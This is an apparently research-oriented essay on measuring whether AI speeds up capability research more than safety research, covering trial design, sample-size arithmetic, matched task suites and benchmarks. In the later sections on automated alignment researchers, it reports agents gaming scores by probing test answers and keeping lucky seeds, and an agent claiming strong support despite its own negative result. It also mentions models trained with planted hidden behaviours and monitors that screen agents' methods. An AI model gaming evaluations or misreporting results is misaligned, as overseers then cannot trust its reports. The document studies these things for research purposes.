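METR lists six ways to continue, three of which are trials. The first is a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay. Someone who would refuse to give up AI for half of a two-month period might agree to give it up for two days. But a two-day experiment would leave out longer projects, and people who have worked with agents for a year may be out of practice without them. Becker and colleagues had already pointed out that a speedup can come from people working less well without AI as well as from their working better with it.

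The experimenters could also set the tasks themselves, so that participants can't withhold any. Earlier trials did this and found large gains. In one, programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript 56% faster with AI, but programs like it are common in models' training data, and the task required no knowledge of an existing project. The experimenters would also have to make the tasks for alignment and capability research equivalent, which is a separate difficulty.

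A trial could instead randomise people rather than tasks, so that each participant always works with AI or never does. Participants would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks. However, half of them would have to give up AI entirely, and METR expects that even more people would refuse. The trial would also need more data, because it could no longer compare the same person's work with and without AI. With about fourteen tasks per programmer, as in the follow-up, it would need 2.3 times as many tasks if differences between people account for a tenth of the variation that the forecasts leave unexplained.

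The remaining three proposals do not use random assignment. Transcripts and public code repositories show how people work with AI, but not how long the work would have taken without it. Questionnaires ask people to estimate that time, so the answers depend on how well they can imagine working without AI. Tests of agents working alone have a clear outcome, but they involve no person, so they cannot measure how much faster a person works with AI.

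### Trials closer to research

Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers and found that those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, according to *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026). Less experienced developers gained more, which is a reason to match participants on experience when comparing alignment research with capability research.

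The same article describes a 2026 experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues in which 69 students, researchers and developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but the median share of correct answers to technical questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. That drop may be acceptable in web development, but researchers need to know exactly what their code compared before they have a result.

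*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a trial on machine-learning research, had 35 student teams write one-page research proposals, some with an AI partner and some with only human teammates. Human reviewers found no significant difference in quality, and the students who worked with AI reported less speedup than they had expected. The two kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one case out of twenty, so differences in difficulty between questions could have hidden an effect or produced one. An AI judge did prefer the AI-assisted proposals, which is a reason to use human graders who don't know how the results were produced.

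Some newer trials give AI to every participant. In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026) registered a trial with early-career economists in which the control group gets a general-purpose AI and the other group gets a specialised research tool. Nobody has to give up AI, and the trial will measure what the specialised tool adds, but not how much faster either group works than it would without AI. A trial on AI researchers could similarly give the control group last year's model and the other group the current one. It would then measure how much a year of AI progress had sped up alignment and capability research, which for many purposes is more useful than knowing the speedup compared with no AI.

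Inside AI companies, the evidence comes from sources other than randomised trials. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic relied on benchmark scores, interviews and informal staff polls. Chan and colleagues note that once researchers have timed people on a set of tasks, testing AI agents alone on the same tasks costs little. Testing people working with AI is expensive, but measuring a speedup requires it.

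### A trial for the speedup ratio

A trial of the comparison itself could keep most of METR's design. Safety and capability researchers each list tasks from their own work and forecast the time without AI. For every researcher, and separately for each type of task if she does both, chance assigns half the tasks to AI. The regression gains two terms:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{AI}_i + \beta_2\,S_i + \beta_3\,(\text{AI}_i \times S_i) + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

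$S_i$ is 1 for a safety task and 0 for a capability task. AI multiplies the time for capability tasks by $e^{\beta_1}$ and the time for safety tasks by $e^{\beta_1+\beta_3}$. Inverting both to get speedups and dividing the capability speedup by the safety speedup leaves

$$\text{speedup ratio} = e^{\beta_3}$$

The coefficient $\beta_3$, called the interaction term, measures how much the effect of AI depends on the type of task. If $\beta_3$ is zero, AI helps both fields equally. Becker and colleagues used an equation of this form to check whether AI's effect differed between programmers with and without Cursor experience.

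An advantage of using $\beta_3$ is that errors affect it only if they differ between the fields. For example, if everybody forgets a tenth of the time they spend on tasks with AI, both speedups come out too high by the same factor, and their ratio is still right.

The price is sample size. The design has four cells: safety and capability tasks, each with and without AI. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the unexplained variation in log time, the average of a cell with $n$ tasks has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The interaction term combines four such averages, so its variance is $4\sigma^2/n$ and its standard error $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be 2.8 times its standard error. With $\sigma = 0.8$ and a true ratio of 1.25, whose logarithm is 0.223,

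$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 2 \times 0.8}{0.223}\right)^2 \approx 400$$

That is 400 tasks per cell, or about 1,600 in all. Detecting an average effect of the same size across both fields would take only about 400 tasks in total. To estimate the interaction, the trial must measure AI's effect separately in each field, with half the tasks for each, which doubles the variance of each estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again, so the trial needs four times as many tasks.

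The 0.8 for $\sigma$ is a guess, but it seems reasonable given METR's results. The confidence interval in the first trial implies a $\sigma$ of about 0.6. The interval for the new programmers in the follow-up implies about 0.8, if they did most of the 800 tasks. $\sigma$ may well be higher for research, since it is harder to forecast how long an experiment will take than how long a bug will take to fix. The table gives the total number of tasks for several cases.

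| True speedup ratio | $\sigma = 0.6$ | $\sigma = 0.8$ | $\sigma = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4,980 | 8,850 | 13,820 |
| 1.25 | 910 | 1,610 | 2,520 |
| 1.5 | 280 | 490 | 760 |
| 2 | 90 | 170 | 260 |

With $\sigma = 0.8$, a trial the size of METR's follow-up could reliably detect a ratio of about 1.4 or more. A gap that large between the fields would be enough to worry a company that relies on safety research keeping up, and METR has already shown that a trial of this size is practicable. Establishing that there is no gap is harder. Even with 1,600 tasks, an estimate of exactly 1 would have an interval from 0.86 to 1.17.

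The follow-up shows how imprecise an unplanned comparison of subgroups can be. Returning programmers had a speedup of 1.22x and new ones 1.04x, a ratio of 1.17. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the interval around that ratio runs from about 0.86 to 1.59, so over 800 tasks were not enough to tell whether AI helped one group more than the other.

These calculations also assume that AI speeds up everyone in a field by the same factor, but speedups vary between people. Under that assumption, a trial with 1,600 tasks needs eighty researchers doing twenty tasks each. If individual speedups typically differ from the field's average by about 20%, the trial would need about 106 researchers and 2,100 tasks. Giving each researcher more tasks instead of recruiting more would help only up to a point, because the trial would still sample too few people.

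Having every researcher do both alignment and capability tasks would keep differences in skill with agents from biasing the comparison. Some people in AI companies already do both. Most others would have to take on unfamiliar work, and unfamiliarity was one of the factors that seemed to make AI more useful in METR's first trial. If only the safety researchers took on unfamiliar tasks, the trial would overstate how much AI speeds up capability research.

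Research tasks are also harder to separate than bugs. METR asked its programmers for tasks that were fairly independent of each other, but an interpretability researcher's second experiment depends on the result of her first, so she can't list it in advance. If she wrote the code for the first with AI and reuses it in the second, AI has helped with a task that counts as unaided. It therefore makes more sense to randomise small projects of several days, each with its own question and code, but this makes the trial much more expensive. At two hours a task, 1,600 tasks take 3,200 hours and cost $480,000 at METR's original rate. At twenty hours a task, they would cost $4.8 million and occupy eighty researchers for ten weeks, during which the AI could change.

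Splitting each person's tasks evenly between conditions also requires a long list of tasks from everyone. METR began its first trial with a more balanced method than a coin flip, but dropped it after twenty-five tasks because the programmers' lists were too short.

### Selection in a comparison of two fields

In the interaction design, selection does not bias the comparison if it lowers both speedups by the same factor, but there is no reason to expect this. For example, AI could make half of capability tasks and a quarter of safety tasks four times faster, and have no effect on the rest. The average speedups, calculated on a logarithmic scale, would then be 2x for capability research and 1.41x for safety research. Researchers might, however, withhold half of the tasks that AI speeds up.

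| Who withholds tasks | Capability speedup | Safety speedup | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.00x | 1.41x | 1.41 |
| Researchers in both fields | 1.59x | 1.22x | 1.30 |
| Capability researchers only | 1.59x | 1.41x | 1.12 |
| Safety researchers only | 2.00x | 1.22x | 1.64 |

If both groups behave alike, the ratio moves towards 1, because the field that AI helps more has more tasks to withhold. If they behave differently, the ratio can move in either direction.

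I suspect capability researchers would withhold more. If AI helps them more, they lose more from a day without it. A fee that attracts a volunteer programmer would be small next to the salary of an engineer who trains models, and a company has less reason to let its capability staff slow down for an outside study. Safety researchers may care enough about the answer to accept the inconvenience. These differences would make the measured ratio too low.

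The trial can also only include tasks with a recognisable end, which rules out much conceptual research, such as working out whether a threat model makes sense. Safety researchers would therefore tend to submit more of their coding than their conceptual work. If AI helps less with conceptual work, the trial will overestimate the safety speedup and again underestimate the ratio of capability speedup to safety speedup.

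The bias could also run the other way. Someone who builds evaluations may depend on agents as heavily as any training engineer, and a small safety team with a model release approaching might be the first to refuse. Safety researchers would then withhold the tasks AI speeds up most, and the trial would exaggerate capability research's advantage. I find this less likely for the two fields as a whole, though it could easily be true of a particular company. If capability researchers are the ones who withhold more of these tasks, a measured ratio clearly above 1 would be fairly good evidence of a real gap, but a ratio of 1 would be weak evidence that there is none.

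A trial could at least measure how much work researchers in each field withhold. Researchers would enter all their planned tasks, with forecasts, and only then mark the ones they refuse to do without AI. Since METR's programmers could tell which tasks AI would help with most, the forecasts for the refused tasks would indicate how much the trial was missing in each field. Requiring researchers to do fewer tasks without AI would also reduce refusals. If they had to do one task in five without AI, rather than half, detecting a ratio of 1.25 would take about 2,500 tasks instead of 1,600, but the number done without AI would fall from 800 to 500.

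## Matched tasks from safety and capability research

When experimenters set the tasks, participants cannot withhold any, but the choice of tasks can determine which field AI appears to help more. For example, comparing a poorly defined interpretability problem with a simple bug in training code would make AI look far more useful for capability research. To guard against this, experimenters can pair each safety task with a capability task of similar length and amount of coding.

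Fixed tasks also make the comparison less noisy. In METR's trials, one programmer did each job once, so differences in difficulty between jobs added noise. Several people can do the same fixed task, some with AI and some without, so its difficulty affects both groups equally.

### Building a matched pair

A researcher building a task suite starts with the issue trackers, experiment logs, merged code and lab notes that record what people in both fields did. She samples tasks at random, with probability proportional to their length, so that the sample represents hours of work rather than log entries. She includes abandoned tasks, because otherwise the sample would contain only work that turned out well. She draws the tasks before anyone tries an agent on them.

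For each task, she then records five attributes.

- **Human time**, the hours a competent person needs without AI. Recent project records can't supply this, because researchers now do much of their work with agents. She needs either records from before agents or somebody willing to do the task afresh by hand.
- **Share of coding**, the fraction of those hours that goes on writing, running and debugging code.
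- **Compute**. If a task needs a two-day training run, nobody can finish it in less than two days, however good the AI.
- **Delay before feedback**, the time between trying an idea and learning whether it worked.
- **Clarity of specification**, or how much the person must decide about what counts as done.

The time people take to complete a task is the most expensive data to collect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how METR measures it for HCAST, its set of software tasks. People work in the same environment as the agents, with the same instructions and no AI assistants. They succeeded in 61% of attempts, and 110 of 189 tasks had at least one success. For the others, METR uses a forecast by the task's creator or someone familiar with the task. Many research tasks take at least eight hours, but of the 31 tasks in METR's 2026 suite estimated to take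 that long, only five have measured times.

Clarity is the hardest attribute to quantify. METR scores its tasks on sixteen "messiness" factors, and the average task has 3.2 of them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) instead varies the instructions agents receive before building a benchmark: general rules alone, a single sentence of intent, or a detailed specification with hand-picked source material. The builder of a matched suite could write every task at those three levels and pair only tasks at the same level.

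She can now look for the closest partner for each capability task, using a distance such as

$$d = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - y_k|}{s_k}$$

where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the values of attribute $k$ for the two tasks, and $s_k$ is how much that attribute typically varies. Hours and compute go in as logarithms, so that two hours against four counts the same as ten against twenty. She sets a maximum distance in advance and drops any task without a partner inside it. The dropped tasks will often be the most typical of their field, such as a month of threat modelling or a very large training run, so she should publish the share of working hours they represent.

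### A worked pair

One example of a capability task is a test that Anthropic runs on each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code.

The safety half can come from *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), in which agents search for the feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that matches a concept. An SAE breaks down a language model's internal state into a large set of features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as cats or tax filings. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and must pick the feature out of 131,072 that best represents it. It writes test sentences, sees which features they activate, rules out lookalikes and submits its choice. The evaluator measures how strongly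 the feature responds to the concept, how well it separates Portuguese from text such as English sentences about Portugal, and whether amplifying it makes the model write in Portuguese.

The two tasks are currently a poor match. Tan and colleagues provide an interface that returns activations for up to 64 sentences at a time, so the search involves little programming. The builder can remove the interface and require participants to write the code that records and amplifies features. The values in this table are invented.

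| Attribute | Training script | Feature search with interface | Feature search without interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 6 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Share of coding | 70% | 10% | 65% |
| Compute | 2 chip-hours | 0.2 chip-hours | 1.5 chip-hours |
| Delay before feedback | 5 minutes | Seconds | 5 minutes |
| Specification | Target speed and correctness tests | One-sentence concept | Concept and a written standard for the feature |

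The last column matches the training script fairly closely. To get the pair's speedup ratio, the builder has people do each task, including any rework, with and without AI until the result meets the task's standard.

Two tasks that require the same amount of coding may still use very different software. The guide *Automating AI safety: what we can do today*, written when Claude 3.7 was in use, reports that agents made small mistakes with PyTorch, the standard library for training models, but misunderstood the basic structure of specialised interpretability packages. Newer agents may have overcome this. If they haven't, whoever builds the matched tasks has to decide whether unfamiliar software is incidental to the task or a normal part of interpretability research.

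### Whether to match on checkability

The same decision is harder for checkability. In the worked pair, the engineer can time her script and run the correctness tests whenever she likes, but the interpretability researcher doesn't see a score until she submits her feature. The builder could remove this difference by giving the researcher the scoring program.

Suppose the training script takes six hours by hand and 1.5 with AI, a speedup of 4x. With the scoring program, the feature search takes the same times. Without it, the search takes eight hours by hand. With AI it takes four, a speedup of 2x, because the researcher has to check the agent's claims herself. The speedup ratio (training script to feature search) is therefore 1 with the scoring program and 2 without it.

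If AI helps less with safety research because the results are hard to check, matching safety and capability tasks on how easily their results can be checked would hide the gap by removing its cause. Similarly, a study of men's and women's pay that compared only people with the same job title would miss any effect of who gets promoted.

Alignment research is probably inherently hard to check. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research must show what nobody can make the system do. For example, one fast run proves that a training script is fast, but a hundred harmless answers don't prove that a model will never give a harmful one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that people supervise many alignment tasks poorly, so the results contain systematic errors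 that nobody detects. Neither paper measures how much this slows research down.

Checkability also varies within a field. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that methods for locating the parts of a model that produce a behaviour are increasingly automatic, while explaining what those parts do still largely requires human analysis. Someone who built a task set only from checkable tasks would therefore leave out the work of explaining what the parts do.

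If the safety and capability tasks differ in how easily their results can be checked, the comparison confuses a task's subject with its type. Capability research has open-ended problems too, such as working out why a model's writing has become dull. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found preliminary evidence that agents cannot yet conduct open-ended AI research on their own, and that limitation does not depend on whether the research concerns safety. If the suite contains vague safety tasks and precise capability tasks, a ratio of 2 between the speedups may reflect only the difference in vagueness.

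The builder can resolve much of the dilemma by deciding which of two questions she wants to answer. The like-for-like question is whether AI helps less with a safety task than with a capability task of the same type. The natural-mix question is how much AI speeds up each field overall, given the mix of tasks people actually do. A company that needs its safeguards ready at the same time as its model needs the natural-mix answer. A team deciding how to improve its research tools would learn more from the like-for-like answer, because similar speedups in both fields on checkable tasks would suggest that building better tests for safety work could close much of the gap.

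The builder can run each safety task with and without the scoring program. In the example, giving the researcher the program lowers the ratio from 2 to 1, so checkability accounts for the whole gap. With real tasks, checkability might account for only part of the gap, and comparing the two versions would show how much.

### Separating task mix from the difference within tasks

A decomposition that economists use to study wage gaps links the answers to the two questions. The example below divides research into coding, analysis and conceptual work, and uses invented figures for the hours spent on each before AI and for the speedups.

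| Type of work | Share of capability hours | Share of safety hours | Capability speedup | Safety speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4x | 4x |
| Analysis | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2x | 1.5x |
| Conceptual work | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2x | 1.1x |

The average speedup for each field is a geometric mean weighted by hours, which equals value uplift under the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$S_C = 4^{0.6} \times 2^{0.3} \times 1.2^{0.1} \approx 2.88 \qquad S_S = 4^{0.4} \times 1.5^{0.3} \times 1.1^{0.3} \approx 2.02$$

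The speedup ratio is therefore 1.42. To see where it comes from, give the safety researcher the capability speedups but leave her hours as they are. Her average rises to 2.26x. The remaining distance from 2.26x to 2.88x, a factor of 1.27, comes from task mix: she spends less time on coding and more on conceptual work. The distance from 2.02x to 2.26x, a factor of 1.12, comes from AI helping her less with the same type of work. In logarithms, where $w_j$ is the share of hours spent on type $j$ and $s_j$ its speedup,

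$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{S_C}{S_S}}_{0.353} = \underbrace{\sum_j (w_j^C - w_j^S)\ln s_j^C}_{\text{task mix: } 0.241} + \underbrace{\sum_j w_j^S \ln\frac{s_j^C}{s_j^S}}_{\text{within tasks: } 0.112}$$

Task mix accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the fields. A suite that matched every task by type, in the same proportions as safety research, would give a ratio of 1.12, which understates the gap because it leaves out the effect of task mix.

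The split depends somewhat on the method. The share explained by task mix rises to 73% if the difference in hours is valued at the safety speedups instead of the capability speedups. If uplift on old tasks is used instead of the geometric mean, the ratio is 1.49, and task mix again explains about two thirds of it.

The choice of categories matters more. Suppose that in both fields AI speeds up analysis 2.5x when a program can check the result and 1.25x when it can't, and that two thirds of capability analysis is checkable but only a quarter of safety analysis is. The average speedup for analysis is then roughly 2x in capability research and 1.5x in safety research, as in the table. If the builder treats checkable and uncheckable analysis as separate types, AI helps both fields equally with each type, and the share of the gap due to task mix rises above 90%. Matching pairs of tasks on checkability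 likewise moves part of the gap out of the tasks and into the mix, where the suite doesn't measure it.

The decomposition also helps in choosing what to improve. With the figures in the table, raising the speedup for analysis in safety research to 2x, the same as in capability research, would lower the ratio from 1.42 to 1.31. Doubling the speedup for conceptual work in both fields would lower the ratio to 1.24, because safety researchers do three times as much conceptual work as capability researchers.

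### Benchmarks of capability research

Nobody seems to have published a suite of matched pairs, but a builder could take many of the capability halves from existing benchmarks.

RE-Bench gives agents and human experts the same AI research tasks, with a budget of eight hours. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than the experts on short time budgets and worse on long ones. METR allowed the experts to use AI tools, so the human times in RE-Bench do not quite measure work without AI.

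MLE-bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions, and an agent wins a medal if its entry would have earned one against the human competitors. The best medal rate rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. By November, *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026) reported 76% in a single run with 48 hours per task.

In PaperBench, agents try to replicate machine-learning papers. In early 2025, the best agent scored 27%, compared with 41% for human experts on the same subset of papers, but these figures are now dated. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a newer test, agents get whatever the researchers released with their paper. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% of those that lacked the trained models, and 12% of those without code. Anyone matching safety and capability replication tasks therefore needs to match what was released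 with each paper.

The most striking results come from Anthropic's training-code task, in which Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3x as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52x as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. These multiples measure the speed of the code, not of research, so the ratio of Claude's result to a human's doesn't show how much Claude speeds up an engineer's work. Anthropic cautions that the multiples depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that they don't translate into faster training in practice.

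Calculating a research speedup would require knowing how long Claude took to reach 4x. If it took half an hour and the human took six hours, the speedup at that level would be 12x, whether Claude went on to reach 10x or 52x. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this approach to compare models with human experts. It takes the final score of whichever did worse, finds when the other first reached that score, and divides one computing time by the other.

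TasteVal has eight tasks, most of them typical of capability research, such as choosing data for training. At least one, making a model resist adversarial prompts, belongs to safety research. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, implements every experiment for both the models and the human experts, so participants only decide what to try and what to conclude. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing time than the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This result compares the model's experimental judgement with a person's and leaves out most of the help AI gives with coding.

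In the same runs, the estimated rate of improvement also depends on the measure. Frontier models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing time, but its doubling time stayed at 14.6 months throughout when measured by final score. If a capability suite were scored by computing time and a safety suite by final score, the results could show a widening gap even if AI improved equally at both.

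A comparison also needs a rule for refusals. Opus 5.5 and another model refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated those results as missing data. That makes sense for measuring ability, but if models refuse safety tasks more often because those tasks involve harmful prompts, excluding refusals overstates the safety speedup, since a researcher has to do the refused work by hand.

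### Benchmarks of safety research

Benchmarks of safety research are newer. On SAEScientist-Bench, the best of ten agents, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for features chosen by human experts. Agents came close to the experts at separating a concept from similar ones (92.9 against 98.9), but the features they chose had much less effect on what the model wrote (31.5 against 57.8). Some agents misread their own measurements. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 settled on one that had responded more strongly to an English control sentence than to the Portuguese sentence. A researcher working with such an agent would have to spend time rechecking its measurements, and the benchmark score doesn't measure that time.

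Other interpretability benchmarks concern circuits, groups of components that together produce a behaviour. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares an agent's explanations of six published circuits with those of human researchers. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) includes ten replications of well-known interpretability results, the closest equivalent to PaperBench for safety research. In one replication, the agent reported strong support for its hypothesis, although the circuit scored −4.2% of the baseline in the agent's own test.

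A model may also have memorized the answers to famous results it is asked to replicate, which would exaggerate the speedup on safety tasks. Chan and colleagues warn of the same problem with benchmarks that draw on public code and competitions, so an old suite of either safety or capability tasks could distort the ratio.

Auditing is easier to score because researchers can plant the behaviour that the auditor has to find. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours and gave an agent various tools to look for them. Some tools that did well on their own did not help the agent. How the behaviour was planted also changed the difficulty considerably, so someone building a matched pair could adjust the difficulty of the safety task until it took humans as long as the capability task.

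*EvalBuilder* (2026) tests whether agents can build a cheaper benchmark that ranks models in the same order as an expensive one. The task has a clear score, but a cheaper benchmark helps capability teams as much as safety teams, so the task may count as either safety or capability research. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers evaluations of twenty agents and acknowledges that even experts find it hard to judge whether an evaluation is good.

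The few tests of conceptual work mostly measure judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. This agreement rate is weak evidence of how much time the model would save someone writing a proposal.

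### Which benchmarks have human times

Without a human time, a benchmark score cannot become a speedup. The table shows what each benchmark offers for comparison.

| Benchmark | Field | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Capability | Experts' scores within eight hours, AI tools allowed |
| MLE-bench | Capability | Medal thresholds from competitions, no hours |
| PaperBench | Capability | Experts' score on a subset of papers |
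| Anthropic's training-code task | Capability | Four to eight hours to reach 4x |
| TasteVal | Mostly capability | Computing time that experts needed for a given score |
| SAEScientist-Bench | Safety | Features chosen by experts, no hours |
| Circuit replications | Safety | Published explanations, no hours |
| AuditBench | Safety | Planted behaviours, no hours |
| TASTE | Safety | Agreement among researchers, no hours |

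The safety benchmarks mostly provide a correct answer or an expert's opinion, and none appears to include how long a person takes to do the tasks. Experiments with automated alignment researchers have begun to add human baselines (one recruited 28 safety researchers), but only for problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The cheapest useful step would be to pay interpretability researchers to do the twenty tasks in SAEScientist-Bench by hand and record their hours.

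A proper matched suite would take more work. Suppose two people do each task with AI and two without, log times for the same task have a standard deviation of 0.5 between people, and the true log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5 between pairs. These are guesses. The variance of one pair's log ratio is then $4 \times 0.5^2/2 + 0.5^2 = 0.75$, and reliably detecting a ratio of 1.5 takes about 36 pairs. At six hours a task, the attempts without AI would take 864 hours, and those with AI about 350 if the average speedup were 2.5x. Designing the 72 tasks would take longer, 2,160 hours at the 30 hours per task that Jaffe and Sherburn estimate for theirs. Testing each later generation of AI would take only another 350 hours, provided the tasks had not leaked into its training data.

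## Experiments with AI agents that do alignment research

A matched suite would need both human and AI times for the same safety tasks. The closest work so far is a pair of 2026 experiments in which researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme compared automated alignment researchers (AARs) with people. An AAR is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human help. The agents' best methods scored higher than the humans' in both experiments, but neither timed people and agents on the same work.

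### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker model that makes mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* explains that the weak model stands in for humans and the strong model for future AI that is much smarter than them.

Both models were small (0.5 and 4 billion parameters), so a training run took less than two hours. On the main dataset, the model had to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

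$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

For example, suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model instead trains on the weak teacher's labels and is right 75% of the time, its PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000. One of their unusual methods, with a PGR of 0.75, discards the half of the training examples whose weak labels least match how the strong model already groups them.

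The 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method works on new data. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the score each time, so they were in effect optimising against the test data. Some changed the answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result.

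Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on maths and coding data. The best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relies on the strong model's untrained judgement, which is much weaker on code. They also used Anthropic's production training system to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4. The method previously had a PGR of 0.78, but it improved Sonnet 4's result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they extracted the model's judgements poorly, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models.

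This experiment can't be used to calculate a speedup because nobody knows how long people would have taken to reach 0.97. One could instead compare how long each side took to reach 0.23, but the two researchers were only tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment had a larger human baseline. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) studied ten ways models misbehave, including deception, power seeking, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a training method that would reduce the misbehavior in a small open model that showed it.

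Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each of the five agents then read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, proposed a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Approved methods trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

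On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark with a maximum score of 1 has closed half of its headroom. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 50%, 40% and 2% of the headroom on three benchmarks scores 16%, compared with an ordinary average of 31%. If a method closes none of the headroom on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

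Using several benchmarks mattered. When the agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data a model reads), their best method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two related ones.

When the agents had several benchmarks to work with, the top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark they never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also appeared in almost all of the behavioural audits, in which an AI auditor invents conversations to provoke the failure.

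The check that the methods didn't damage general ability was fairly loose. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points on a capability benchmark. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A team preparing a model for release might not accept such a loss, and a quality-adjusted speedup would count any further work needed to repair it.

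Near the top of the leaderboard, audit results also improved less than benchmark scores. For deception, where a lower audit score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winning method 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure and don't regard the pattern as established. If it holds, much of the agents' lead over people on the benchmarks may correspond to little difference in how the trained models behave.

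In another test, closer to real development work, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best result scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This test doesn't measure a speedup either, because Chen and colleagues don't report how long Anthropic's staff took to develop the production training, which also covers more than these ten failures.

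### The human baseline

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They were paid $150 an hour and had up to eight hours per idea to write a proposal under the same rules as the agents. They could use AI to search for papers and write up the proposal, but they had to come up with the idea themselves. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and ran it with three random seeds.

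The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea. But on three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents only had to beat zero or the safety score of an idea that had failed the check. They took an average of 8.6 hours on the other four failures, which implies an average of about 3.5 hours on the first three.

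### Whether the agents were faster

This table shows the results of four calculations that seem about equally reasonable. One divides the researchers' eight hours by the agents' 6.4. All four assume that the researchers used their full eight hours and that the 6.4 hours are clock time.

| Human time | Agent time | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours for one idea | 6.4 hours, average of seven failures | 1.25x |
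| 8 hours for one idea | 8.6 hours, average of the four failures with a valid human score | 0.93x |
| 34 hours for all the ideas on an average failure | 6.4 hours | 5.4x |
| 8 hours for one idea | 32 agent-hours (five agents for 6.4 hours) | 0.25x |

None of these is a real speedup, because the researchers and the agents did different work. The researchers spent their time reading and writing a proposal. The agents' hours also covered coding, training and scoring, but not the literature survey, which other agents had done beforehand.

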